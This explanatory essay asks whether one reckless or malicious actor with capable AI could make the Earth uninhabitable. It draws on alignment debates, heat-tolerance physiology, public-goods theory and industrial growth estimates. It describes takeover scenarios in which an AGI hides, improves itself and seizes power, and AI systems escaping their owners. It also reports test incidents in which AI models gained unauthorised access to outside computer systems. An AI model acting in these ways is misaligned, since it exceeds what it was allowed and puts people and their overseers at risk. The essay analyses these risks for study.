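# Could a single defector make the Earth uninhabitable when everyone else's AI is aligned?

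## What is the worry about a single defector?

The worry is that one actor with very capable AI could make the Earth uninhabitable, even if everyone else's AI does what its owner wants. In this scenario, AI systems run most of the world's economies, managing firms, designing machines, and operating mines, factories and power plants with little human labour. Most of these systems serve their owners faithfully, and most of the owners want the Earth to stay habitable. A defector is an actor (a state, a firm, a group or an AI system) that takes actions all the others avoid because those actions threaten the Earth's habitability. It might let its industry grow until the heat and waste alter the climate, change the composition of the atmosphere, or release machines or organisms that copy themselves.

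Danger could remain even if most AI is aligned, because the usual definition of alignment is narrow. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. The assistant can buy apples for someone who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment.

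That definition mentions only the operator. Christiano deliberately set aside the problem of working out which goals are right. So an intent-aligned AI working for a reckless mine owner will try to dig the mine. It will probably warn the owner first, since most owners would want to know about a danger to their own lives. But if the owner dismisses the warning, the AI's obedience doesn't protect anyone else. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, guessed that humanity could survive several human-controlled superintelligences if only a few governments held them, and even then not indefinitely.

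### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes an automated economy that uses up the resources people need to live. In this story, called the Production Web, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that hold back from using it fall behind, and soon the most automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade mainly with one another. Once manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, the firms no longer need outside suppliers.

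The human staff retire on generous terms. Goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that the firms do harm, and the firms' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time people understand, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to shut them down. Resources that humans need and machines do not ("arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen") are then used up or spoiled until people can no longer survive. Critch also wrote a fast version, in which factories that build factories spread over the Earth's surface. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. These figures are part of the fiction, and Critch took no position on how fast this could really happen.

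Critch wrote the Production Web as a story in which no single actor is to blame. Competitive pressure drives the outcome regardless of which firm takes which step, so aligning or closing one company would change little. This is nearly the reverse of the single-defector worry, in which almost everybody holds back except one actor. The physical ending is the same, however, and Critch remarked in passing that a single agency could also build a cascade of factories that covers the Earth.

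Christiano did not find the story convincing, and the objection is strong. A company has no obvious reason to maximise production if its AI is trying to benefit the shareholders. An aligned firm would automate, trade and invest as hard as any other, but the proceeds would go to people who need food and oxygen. If either ran short, the firm's AI would put as much effort into securing it as into building new factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would have explained to the board where things were heading.

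Christiano also did not think that competition would leave the firm no choice. Suppose everyone else saves 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%. Christiano estimated that the owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps the argument. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy's output.

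Critch answered that boards under pressure from rivals would tell their automated executives to stop checking in, and that each board would regret this and wish the others would stop doing it. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while knowingly leading them to their deaths a central example of misalignment, and he seems right. If intent alignment holds across the economy, the Production Web has trouble getting started.

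But this argument is about typical firms. It assumes that the owners want to live and listen to advice, and that their AI knows what would kill them and still works for them. Those conditions could hold almost everywhere and fail in one place. Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side in the exchange, expected the leading powers, advised by aligned AI, to strike the bargains needed to prevent their own destruction. But he allowed that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. How much one failure matters then depends on whether it could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, as one low point in a dyke can flood all the land behind it.

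### Careless, malicious, misled, or out of control

Defectors differ according to which of those conditions fails.

A careless defector goes ahead even though its AI has properly warned it of the danger. It would usually do so for money or advantage, since it keeps the gain while the damage falls on everyone, mostly later. This actor doesn't want to ruin the planet, so payments or penalties might change its mind.

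They are much less likely to sway a malicious defector, who wants to cause the damage or be able to threaten it. Intent alignment makes this case worse because an obedient AI tries to do as it is told, while an AI with scruples of its own might refuse to help.

The misled defector wants to live, listens to its AI, and gets bad advice. Christiano's definition explicitly allows for this, since an aligned assistant may not know enough about the world to foresee a side effect. Better AI ought to make such mistakes rarer, because a system that can run industry on a planetary scale should also be good at forecasting the effects of that industry. We can't be as confident of this for actions nobody has tried before, such as releasing a new kind of organism.

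Finally, the defector may be an AI system that its owner no longer controls. This is more likely to happen to careless people, but it can also happen to careful ones, because an aligned AI may build an unaligned one by mistake, as Christiano also pointed out. Unlike a human defector, such a system does not need farmland, drinking water or oxygen. A human owner who destroys these has to live with the result or shelter from it, but machines could keep working if they can maintain themselves without people.

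### What would count as ruin

Here, a habitable environment is one with the temperature, air, water, land and living systems that people need to survive without sealed shelters. A domed city on a dead planet might keep its residents alive for a long time, but the environment outside would still be uninhabitable. Damage is irreversible when neither nature nor any available technology can undo it in time for the people who depend on what was lost. For example, if a forest takes three hundred years to grow back, its loss is irreversible for the people who lived off it.

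It also helps to distinguish three levels of harm. In mass death, millions or billions of people die, but the land, air and water stay fit for the survivors. A pandemic could do this without damaging farmland. Loss of most habitable land means that people can no longer live unsheltered on most of the land where they could before. If the loss were slow enough, they might move, though it is hard to imagine billions of people doing so peacefully. Extinction is much harder for a defector to cause than either, because the damage has to reach every surviving group, including those on remote islands, near the poles and in shelters, and last longer than their supplies. A defector who can cause mass death may therefore be nowhere near able to cause extinction. The title question of an uninhabitable Earth is mostly about the loss of habitable land.

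### The heat limit of the human body

Physiology gives a rough numerical limit for one part of habitability, temperature. The relevant measure is wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth in a strong draught. It is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. In dry air it is far below the ordinary air temperature, and at 100% humidity the two are equal. Sweating cools a person in much the same way as the wet cloth cools the thermometer.

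Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, derived a limit on survivable heat from how the body cools itself. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat, which it must shed. Its core stays near 37 °C, and the skin must be cooler than the core for heat to flow outwards, which normally means 35 °C or less. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet it is or hard the wind blows. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the body therefore stores its own heat, which it can do for only a few hours. Sherwood and Huber thought the figure might be a degree or two off. They also assumed generous conditions, with a naked person, soaked with water, resting in the shade in a gale.

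To turn this into an amount of global warming, they started from the present climate. In their data for 1999 to 2008, the highest wet-bulb temperatures on Earth were about 30 to 31 °C, and the most common yearly peak on land was 26 to 27 °C. A 5 °C rise in wet-bulb temperature would push the places with the highest peaks past 35 °C, and an 8.5 °C rise would bring the typical place to that limit. In their climate model, wet-bulb peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than higher latitudes. Dividing the two rises by 0.75 shows that the first small zones would pass the limit at about 7 °C of global warming, and that such zones would include the places where most people now live at 11 to 12 °C. They wrote that 10 °C of warming would likely cut habitable land nearly in half.

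Air conditioning would keep some people alive beyond the limit, but they would depend on their buildings as they would on sealed shelters. Sherwood and Huber doubted that it could save most of humanity, since billions could not afford it, it would not protect outdoor workers or other species, and any power failure could kill people.

Later work has mostly moved the limit down. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used laboratory measurements on young, healthy volunteers doing very light activity. In humid heat, the volunteers' core temperature kept rising once the wet-bulb temperature reached about 30.6 °C. In hotter, drier air, this happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures. With 4 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, people would spend about 5.6 billion person-hours a year above the old limit and about 1,080 billion above the measured one. About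 2.7 billion people would spend at least a week each year above the measured limit, counting every eight hours as a day. Keeping warming under 2 °C would avoid nearly all of this exposure.

The volunteers in those experiments were nowhere near death. They had only reached the point where the body can no longer keep its core temperature from climbing. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested how fast it climbs by putting 12 people in a heat chamber for up to nine hours at a time. The turning point was about 32.3 °C wet-bulb. At 33.7 °C, core temperature rose steadily, on course for heat stroke within ten hours, and many of the participants could not finish the session, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. At 30.9 °C, it still rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have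 taken more than a day. Nights are usually a little cooler, so whether someone survives could depend on how fast their temperature rises.

Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled death from heat, assuming that it occurs at a core temperature of 43 °C. They estimated that the limit for surviving six hours in the shade is between 25.8 and 34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults and between 21.9 and 33.7 °C for people over 65, depending on humidity. The high values apply to very humid air, where the old limit of 35 °C is fairly accurate. In dry heat, people die at much lower wet-bulb temperatures because they cannot produce sweat as fast as the air can evaporate it. At 10% humidity, an older person would not survive six hours at an air temperature above 46.4 °C, while the 35 °C rule implies that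 they could survive more than 60 °C.

Some heatwaves have already crossed these lower limits. The University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) reports that researchers applied a model of this kind to six of them, in cities from Seville in 2003 to Mecca and Bangkok in 2024. Wet-bulb temperatures peaked between 24.3 and 30.9 °C, and all six events passed the threshold for survival, chiefly for older people in direct sun. In Phoenix and in Larkana, Pakistan, older people could not have survived some periods even in the shade, according to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026).

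Some revisions raise the limit. *HomoTherm* (2026) compared four models of body heat. The one that holds the skin at 35 °C reproduced the old limit, while the other three put it above 37 °C. Measurements on people should count for more than any of these models, and Meade's volunteers were already heading for heat stroke at 33.7 °C. The review *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) recommends replacing the single number with critical combinations of conditions, including humidity, airflow and activity. That seems sensible for public health, but a rough number is still useful for judging a planet-wide change.

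The lower limits imply mass death at less warming, but they are weaker evidence that land would become uninhabitable, since people still live in places as hot as Phoenix. By Sherwood and Huber's arithmetic, a limit of 30.6 °C instead of 35 °C would bring the typical place on land to the threshold at 5 or 6 °C of warming rather than 11 or 12 °C. This rough calculation counts any place that reaches the threshold once a year, which would make it dangerous in a bad week but not yet uninhabitable. Even 10 °C of warming would leave about half of today's habitable land below the 35 °C limit, so a defector who wanted to cause extinction by heat stress alone would have to cause much more warming than that. Whether anyone could grow food on the remaining land is a separate question.

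## Why might the care of all the others not be enough?

Seth Herd's 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the careful majority may lose even if every AI does what its owner wants. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

According to Herd, the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average. An AI that follows instructions also looks easier to build than one with good values of its own, and its makers can correct it when they notice a mistake. So the first AGIs will probably be built to follow instructions.

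Also, nobody stops other people from developing AGI too. Herd uses the term pivotal act for a drastic step that prevents anyone else from doing so. A common example is a swarm of tiny robots that melts the world's AI chips. But if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build such robots. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch everybody closely to prevent new ones. They might not dare to try, because this could fail or set off a nuclear war.

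That leaves a growing number of holders, each with an AGI that can soon design better versions of itself. Eventually, one holder tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could set up self-replicating industry, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and develop weapons until it had one that would win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would do better if nobody did. Here there are many players and only one round, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. Whoever attacks first probably wins. If vicious people attack first while better ones hope for peace, the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

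Herd focuses mainly on the risk of conquest, and a conqueror would normally want a planet worth having. But Herd adds in a footnote that an intact Earth would only be a bonus, since the long-term prize goes to whoever is most vicious.

### Replies to Herd

The best objection from Herd's readers is that two of these steps contradict each other. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a winning first attack is a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't stop others from building AGI and displacing the attacker later. Another reader answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be difficult. It would probably be bloody, so decent people might put it off until it would be even bloodier, and the worst person might act first.

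That answer saves part of Herd's argument, because it depends on who is willing to attack rather than who is able to. The objection also matters less for habitability than for conquest. A conqueror has to suppress every rival afterwards, while someone who ruins the atmosphere only has to do it once, so an attack could fail completely as a conquest and still leave the Earth uninhabitable.

Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage in any field except perhaps biotechnology. Eli Tyre, whom Herd cites as reaching similar conclusions, tried to work out when attackers would have one. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre argues that the need for a pivotal act depends on two conditions: conflict between powerful AIs must be decided by a method that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody must be able to develop and use that method cheaply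 or quietly. Tyre found this quite plausible, because an attacker can search all the possible methods for one that fits. Biotechnology alone might therefore be enough, if a biological attack can do the required damage.

Several readers were more hopeful about cooperation. One pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, so if a race to attack first is likely to end in disaster and a cooperative way out exists, each AI should tell its owner so. This ought to help with careless owners but not malicious ones, who already know that the outcome is bad for others. Herd had noted that the nuclear powers have deterred one another so far, but that there are only nine of them. Another reader replied that having more owners might even make the world safer, since everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. But deterrence requires an attacker whom the others can identify and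 who minds being destroyed, so it does little against an AI that has escaped its owner and hidden copies of itself.

Herd thought none of these suggestions would work, but the discussion did change Herd's forecast. Herd now expects the first groups to control AGI to see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before too many others catch up. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AI widely and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values, before a sociopath gets hold of the obedient one.

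*"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, an essay against plans of this kind, argues that the case for one team forcibly shutting down all the others is flawed, and that institutions are harmed by believing it. Whether or not the essay is right, Herd's revised forecast drops the step in which nobody acts. It still claims that if the number of holders keeps growing and nothing restrains them, one of them will eventually do something terrible. That claim is much easier to defend, but its strength depends on how one actor's conduct affects everyone else.

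### Sum, minimum and maximum

In economics, a public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. The standard theory assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount can also equal the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good).

Hirshleifer's main example, as Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds part of the dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest part and floods everybody. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the original paper, gives the rule as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everybody gets.

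Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defences of a city to illustrate all three rules. Suppose three families put in 6, 5 and 1 days of work. If they all strengthen the same wall, the city gets 12 days' worth of protection. If each family builds its own stretch and the enemy climbs over the lowest, the city gets 1 day's worth. If each builds a complete wall around the city and only the highest one matters, the city gets 6 days' worth.

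| Rule | Protection at first | If the third family stops | If the first family doubles its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| Minimum (weakest-link) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum (best-shot) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the third family is lazy, the city loses a twelfth of its protection under the sum rule, and the other families can easily make up the loss. Under the minimum rule, the city loses all its protection, however hard the others work.

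Hirshleifer thought weakest-link goods were the ones people would be best at providing. Nobody can free-ride by enjoying the benefit while leaving the work to others, because anyone who slacks off loses the benefit too. Brooks gives a two-person version in which contributing costs 1 and each person gains 2, but only if both contribute. If both do, each comes out 1 ahead. A lone contributor loses 1, and if neither contributes, both get nothing. So each wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer contributing together. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports the predicted pattern in laboratory games, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

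This is encouraging, but only if everyone wants the dyke. Varian showed that the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the level of a weakest-link good. A careless defector has a low ratio, and a malicious one, who wants the flood, has a negative ratio. Varian found that adding people makes no difference if they are all alike. If they differ, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cares very little, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. Systems that follow the sum rule become more reliable as they grow, because a larger group is also more likely to include somebody who can do the work easily.

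Doubt about the others can also weaken careful people's resolve. In the two-person game, success is worth twice what each player contributes, so contributing is worthwhile only if the other person is more than 50% likely to do the same. With 200 players and the same payoffs, all 199 others have to contribute, so each must be at least 99.65% reliable. Below that, a careful player would do better to give up too. But survival is worth far more than twice the contribution, so careful actors should accept much worse odds when it is at stake.

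### Which rule fits a habitable Earth?

Total ordinary pollution is the sum of what each polluter emits. If one of 200 equal polluters doubles its emissions, the total rises by half a per cent, and the other 199 can cancel the increase by each cutting about half a per cent. Their care is enough as long as the defector stays roughly the same size. But if its emissions keep doubling, then after eight doublings it emits more than the other 199 put together, and they could not bring the total back to its original level even by cutting their own emissions to zero.

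An organism or machine that spreads by copying itself is much closer to the weakest-link case. Once one actor has released it, the restraint of the other 199 does not slow its spread.

Brooks objects to the dyke story because a careful islander can build a dyke around their own land, and this objection applies here too. If two people split a square island in half, such a dyke would be as long as three sides of the island instead of two. It would cost half as much again but work whatever the neighbour does. Some countries might be able to protect themselves in a similar way, as when an island keeps out a pest through strict quarantine. But nobody can wall off their share of the atmosphere, short of moving into a sealed shelter.

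Many real cases fall between the pure types. Hirshleifer described goods for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones also matter. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls them weaker-link goods. An organism that crosses borders slowly would fit this description, because the country with the worst controls matters most but good controls elsewhere still limit the damage.

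Interception may be a best-shot good, meaning that everyone is safe if any one actor destroys the organism or shuts down the factories in time. For a single such threat, the Earth stays habitable if all actors refrain or if at least one interceptor succeeds. The majority therefore protects itself mainly by being able to stop a defector, and only to a small extent by behaving well itself.

People are most inclined to leave best-shot goods to others. Only the actor with the most to gain relative to its costs has a reason to pay for the interceptor. That might be good enough if the actor is a superpower with a lot to lose, but it would work poorly if several powers each assumed that another was keeping watch.

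Attackers don't have the same difficulty. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, modelled a fight in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. In the equilibrium they describe, a single attacker makes the effort and the others can free-ride because the group needs only one success.

### The chance of at least one defection

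If one defection can be enough, the important number is the chance that at least one actor defects. Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of defecting in a given year. Each then refrains with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one defection is whatever is left:

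1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 actors, about as many as there are countries, had a 0.1% chance of defecting per year, the chance of at least one defection in a given year would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over a century, at least one defection would be practically certain, and we would expect about 20 attempts.

If the others stop 99% of attempts, the chance that a given actor defects and succeeds falls to 0.001% a year, and the chance that any actor does falls to about 0.2% a year. Over a century, that again adds up to about 18%, because the period is a hundred times longer and this offsets the hundredfold drop in each actor's yearly chance of success.

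| Actors (p = 0.1% a year) | At least one attempt in a year | At least one attempt in a century | At least one success in a century if 99% are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 18% | nearly 100% | 18% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The table helps explain why Herd was less worried about a handful of governments than about a large number of actors. To keep the risk at 1% a century with 200 actors, the others would have to stop all but about one in 2,000 attempts. With 10,000 actors, they could let through only one in 100,000.

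Large numbers can help the defenders in the same way. Suppose each of the 199 others has only a 2.3% chance of stopping a given attempt. If those chances are independent, at least one of them will succeed about 99% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since the defenders would probably be using similar sensors, weapons and AI.

### How far to trust the calculation

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and so is the 99%. The formula also makes several assumptions that are at best roughly true.

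One assumption is that actors defect independently. But many of them might use the same AI model, and a flaw that makes one copy give bad advice would affect all the others. Wars and economic crises would also tempt many actors at once. Suppose p is 1% in one year out of ten and zero in the rest, so that the average is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one defection is then about 87% in a crisis year but only about 9% a year on average, half the earlier figure. The expected number of attempts is the same, but they cluster at about two per crisis year, which makes them harder to stop.

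Independence matters even more for interception. "Stopping 99% of attempts" could mean that each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through. It could also mean that the defence has a 99% chance of working against every attempt and a 1% chance of being useless. In the second case, the risk over a century is about 1% instead of 18%, because surviving the first attempt shows that the defence works. The real risk is presumably somewhere in between. If defectors keep inventing new methods, it is nearer to 18%, since stopping one method is little evidence that the defence will stop the next.

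The formula also uses the same p for every actor, but this causes only a small error. If one actor had a 20% chance of defecting and the other 199 had none, the average would still be 0.1%, and the chance of a defection would be 20% instead of 18%. The practical difference is large, though, because the others could concentrate on watching that one actor.

p would not stay the same for a hundred years either. Better advice, stronger institutions and successful interception might lower it. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are low enough relative to what is at stake. A defector who expects to fail 99 times out of 100 and to suffer for it has little reason to try, unless they are indifferent to their own survival. If p halved every decade, the expected number of attempts in a century would fall from 20 to about 3, and the risk with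 99% interception would fall from 18% to about 3%. But n could grow faster than p shrinks as the technology gets cheaper.

The assumption that most favors the defector is that everyone who tries can make the Earth uninhabitable. Most probably couldn't. If only one defector in ten were capable, the chance of a capable attempt would drop from 18% to about 2% a year, and the risk over a century with 99% interception would also be about 2%. If nobody were capable, the risk would be zero however many people tried. The calculation can't show how many would be capable, because that depends on physics, biology and engineering.

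A small risk per actor can become a large one when there are many actors and a lot of time, and even a very good defence may not be enough if the attempts continue. This holds even though 18% a century is not a credible forecast.

### What bears on p today

The record of the nuclear powers offers some evidence about human owners. The nine states have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of very roughly 500 years, and none has started a nuclear exchange. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of starting one, the chance of that record would be about 61%. At 0.5% per year, it would be about 8%. So the record is some evidence against a p much above 0.5%, but we can't use it to tell 0.1% from something far lower. It also comes from a small group of governments that can retaliate against one another. Two hundred holders of powerful AI, some of them firms or private groups, might be much less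 cautious.

An AI that refused to help with something catastrophic would lower p even when its owner was determined. One of Herd's readers doubted that we could rely on such refusals from models that anyone can download and modify, because users can easily remove a model's values without making it much less capable. A malicious owner would have a strong reason to do so.

There is also some evidence of AI systems going beyond their instructions. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that a frontier model had acted against a real software project during a test, though without causing real-world harm. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. All four happened in security tests with the usual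 cyber safeguards off. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

These four incidents don't provide even a rough estimate of the yearly chance that an AI system would try something that could ruin the planet, since breaking into a computer during a security test is a far smaller step. The rate of such incidents also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no others as serious, which works out at one incident in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. In an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times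 higher.

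## How fast could one actor's industry grow?

A country with 1% of the world's output can't ruin the Earth with ordinary industry, because other countries can offset its pollution. That could change if it had self-replicating industry, meaning machines, mines, factories and power plants that together can build copies of themselves without human labour.

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until the whole set has reproduced, so no single machine would have to copy itself.

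Workers are the one input that industry can't manufacture today, so extra factories would have no one to run them. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) explains that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, factories could make the workforce too, and growth would be limited by how long capital takes to reproduce itself.

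For example, suppose a group of automated factories is worth $1 billion and makes $600 million of new factories, machines and robots a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owner reinvests everything, the capital grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by this rate, or about 14 months. The growth compounds continuously, so the owner has 82% more capital after a year, rather than 60%.

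### An estimate from industrial data

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated this rate for a whole economy in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The estimate mainly uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, such as the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder added figures for how much equipment each sector has, how fast it wears out and how many hours it runs.

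The calculation imagines an economy that consumes nothing, trades with nobody and expands every sector at the same rate, g. Its output has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every sector. A gives the materials that each unit of output uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and K the capital needed to produce a unit of output per year. Solving the equation gives the fastest possible steady growth, called the von Neumann growth rate. It also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate, which is very different from today's. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%.

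The table shows Binder's results as each cost is added to the ones above it. The first column is for plants that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and the second is for plants that never stop. An automated economy would probably be somewhere in between.

| Assumption | Growth per year (doubling time), normal stops | Growth per year (doubling time), no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
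| Robots and computers replace labour at a cost | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

The cost of replacing workers with robots has little effect on the doubling time, because a robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, the doubling time in the first column would rise only from about 11 months to 18.

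Delays matter more, because capital tied up in a half-built factory produces nothing. The table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. That is fast, since most factories take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

Running out of metal ores would barely slow growth, but running out of oil might. Binder estimates that building up four times today's capital would use most of the remaining oil. Before counting delays, a fully electric economy would grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of batteries, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed, so 0.45 is probably too high for solar power with today's technology. Coal is plentiful, and a reckless actor who didn't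 care about the climate could burn it, which gives that actor an advantage over a careful one.

The estimate is strongest where it relies on the tables, because they describe processes that already work and Binder found comparable results for other rich countries. It also assumes that robots can replace every worker in mining, construction and manufacturing at these prices, but no data show that they can.

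Another weakness is that the tables count inputs in dollars, so a cheap input gets little weight even if nothing can run without it. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips could be such a bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that the industry could start expanding early. This may well be true of the world as a whole, but it is much less reassuring for a single actor nobody will sell chips to.

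### Starting from today's economy

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the shift from today's mix to the right one, without letting people's consumption fall below today's level.

Machinery and metal production could double within months, since they start so small. Energy would grow the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. If people saved half of all output and new capital took half a year to come into use, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. After that, its growth would approach the speeds in the table. Tearing up existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because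 most are homes or still in use.

Energy also limits how quickly an economy can double. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy that went into making it, an economy running on such panels can't grow faster than 100% a year, compounded continuously. It would therefore take at least eight months or so to double, even if nothing else used any energy. Lighter panels that last a year or two instead of decades would shorten that minimum.

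Starting small is only a modest handicap. Binder considered investors who divert a fixed fraction of the existing economy's output into a separate, self-replicating sector. With 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. With 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the investment. A country with 1% of the world's output could reach that 0.1% by investing a tenth of its income. By the same arithmetic, it could add a second world economy in about twelve years if it could buy the first machines and find room for the rest.

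### Could it go much faster?

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder redesigned production for robots, using only methods that exist now or existed in the past. Automated mines don't need offices or canteens. Machines can be cheaper and wear out sooner, since lasting 30 years adds little value if the economy has grown a billionfold by then. Older methods can also make sense when labour is cheap, because a steel mill of 1947 employed more people but used less machinery. Together, these changes give doubling times of four to eight months. Binder was most confident about removing the offices and less confident about how flimsy machines can be.

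Delays make it hard to go beyond this. In a simple model of Binder's, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ)

where a is the growth rate without delays and τ is the time between making new capital and using it. With a delay of half a year, an economy with a = 1 grows at about 0.7 a year. Making its capital ten times as productive raises that only to about 2.7, nearly four times as fast. To double in weeks, it would have to shorten the delays too.

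Davidson and Hadshar expect that to happen eventually. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching each one through a phone and giving advice. They estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The gaps between average and excellent workers and firms are well documented, but nobody has shown that AI can close them all.

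In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year at first. They again rely mainly on industrial data. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital, which would mean doubling in about two years, and they expect AI to run factories well enough to cut this to a year or less. They give less weight to a second calculation, of how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. The result is five months, but they lengthen it because a rapidly growing robot population would need new factories, not just rented space in old ones.

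The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that physical labour could then double in days or weeks, based on an analogy with animals. In good conditions, fruit flies double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They chose animals with brains because bacteria, which multiply even faster, might be too simple to build a whole economy. But rats find their food ready-made and don't have to smelt metal, make chips or lay power lines, so they are weak evidence for how fast something that does all of this could reproduce.

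The drop from a year to a few weeks relies on learning curves, the tendency of costs to fall as total production rises. From records of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They start from humanoid robots, of which fewer than 100,000 existed when they wrote, and estimate that the number could grow a billionfold before the Earth runs short of energy. Starting there is generous, as they partly acknowledge, because the factories and machines that must grow along with the robots already exist in huge numbers.

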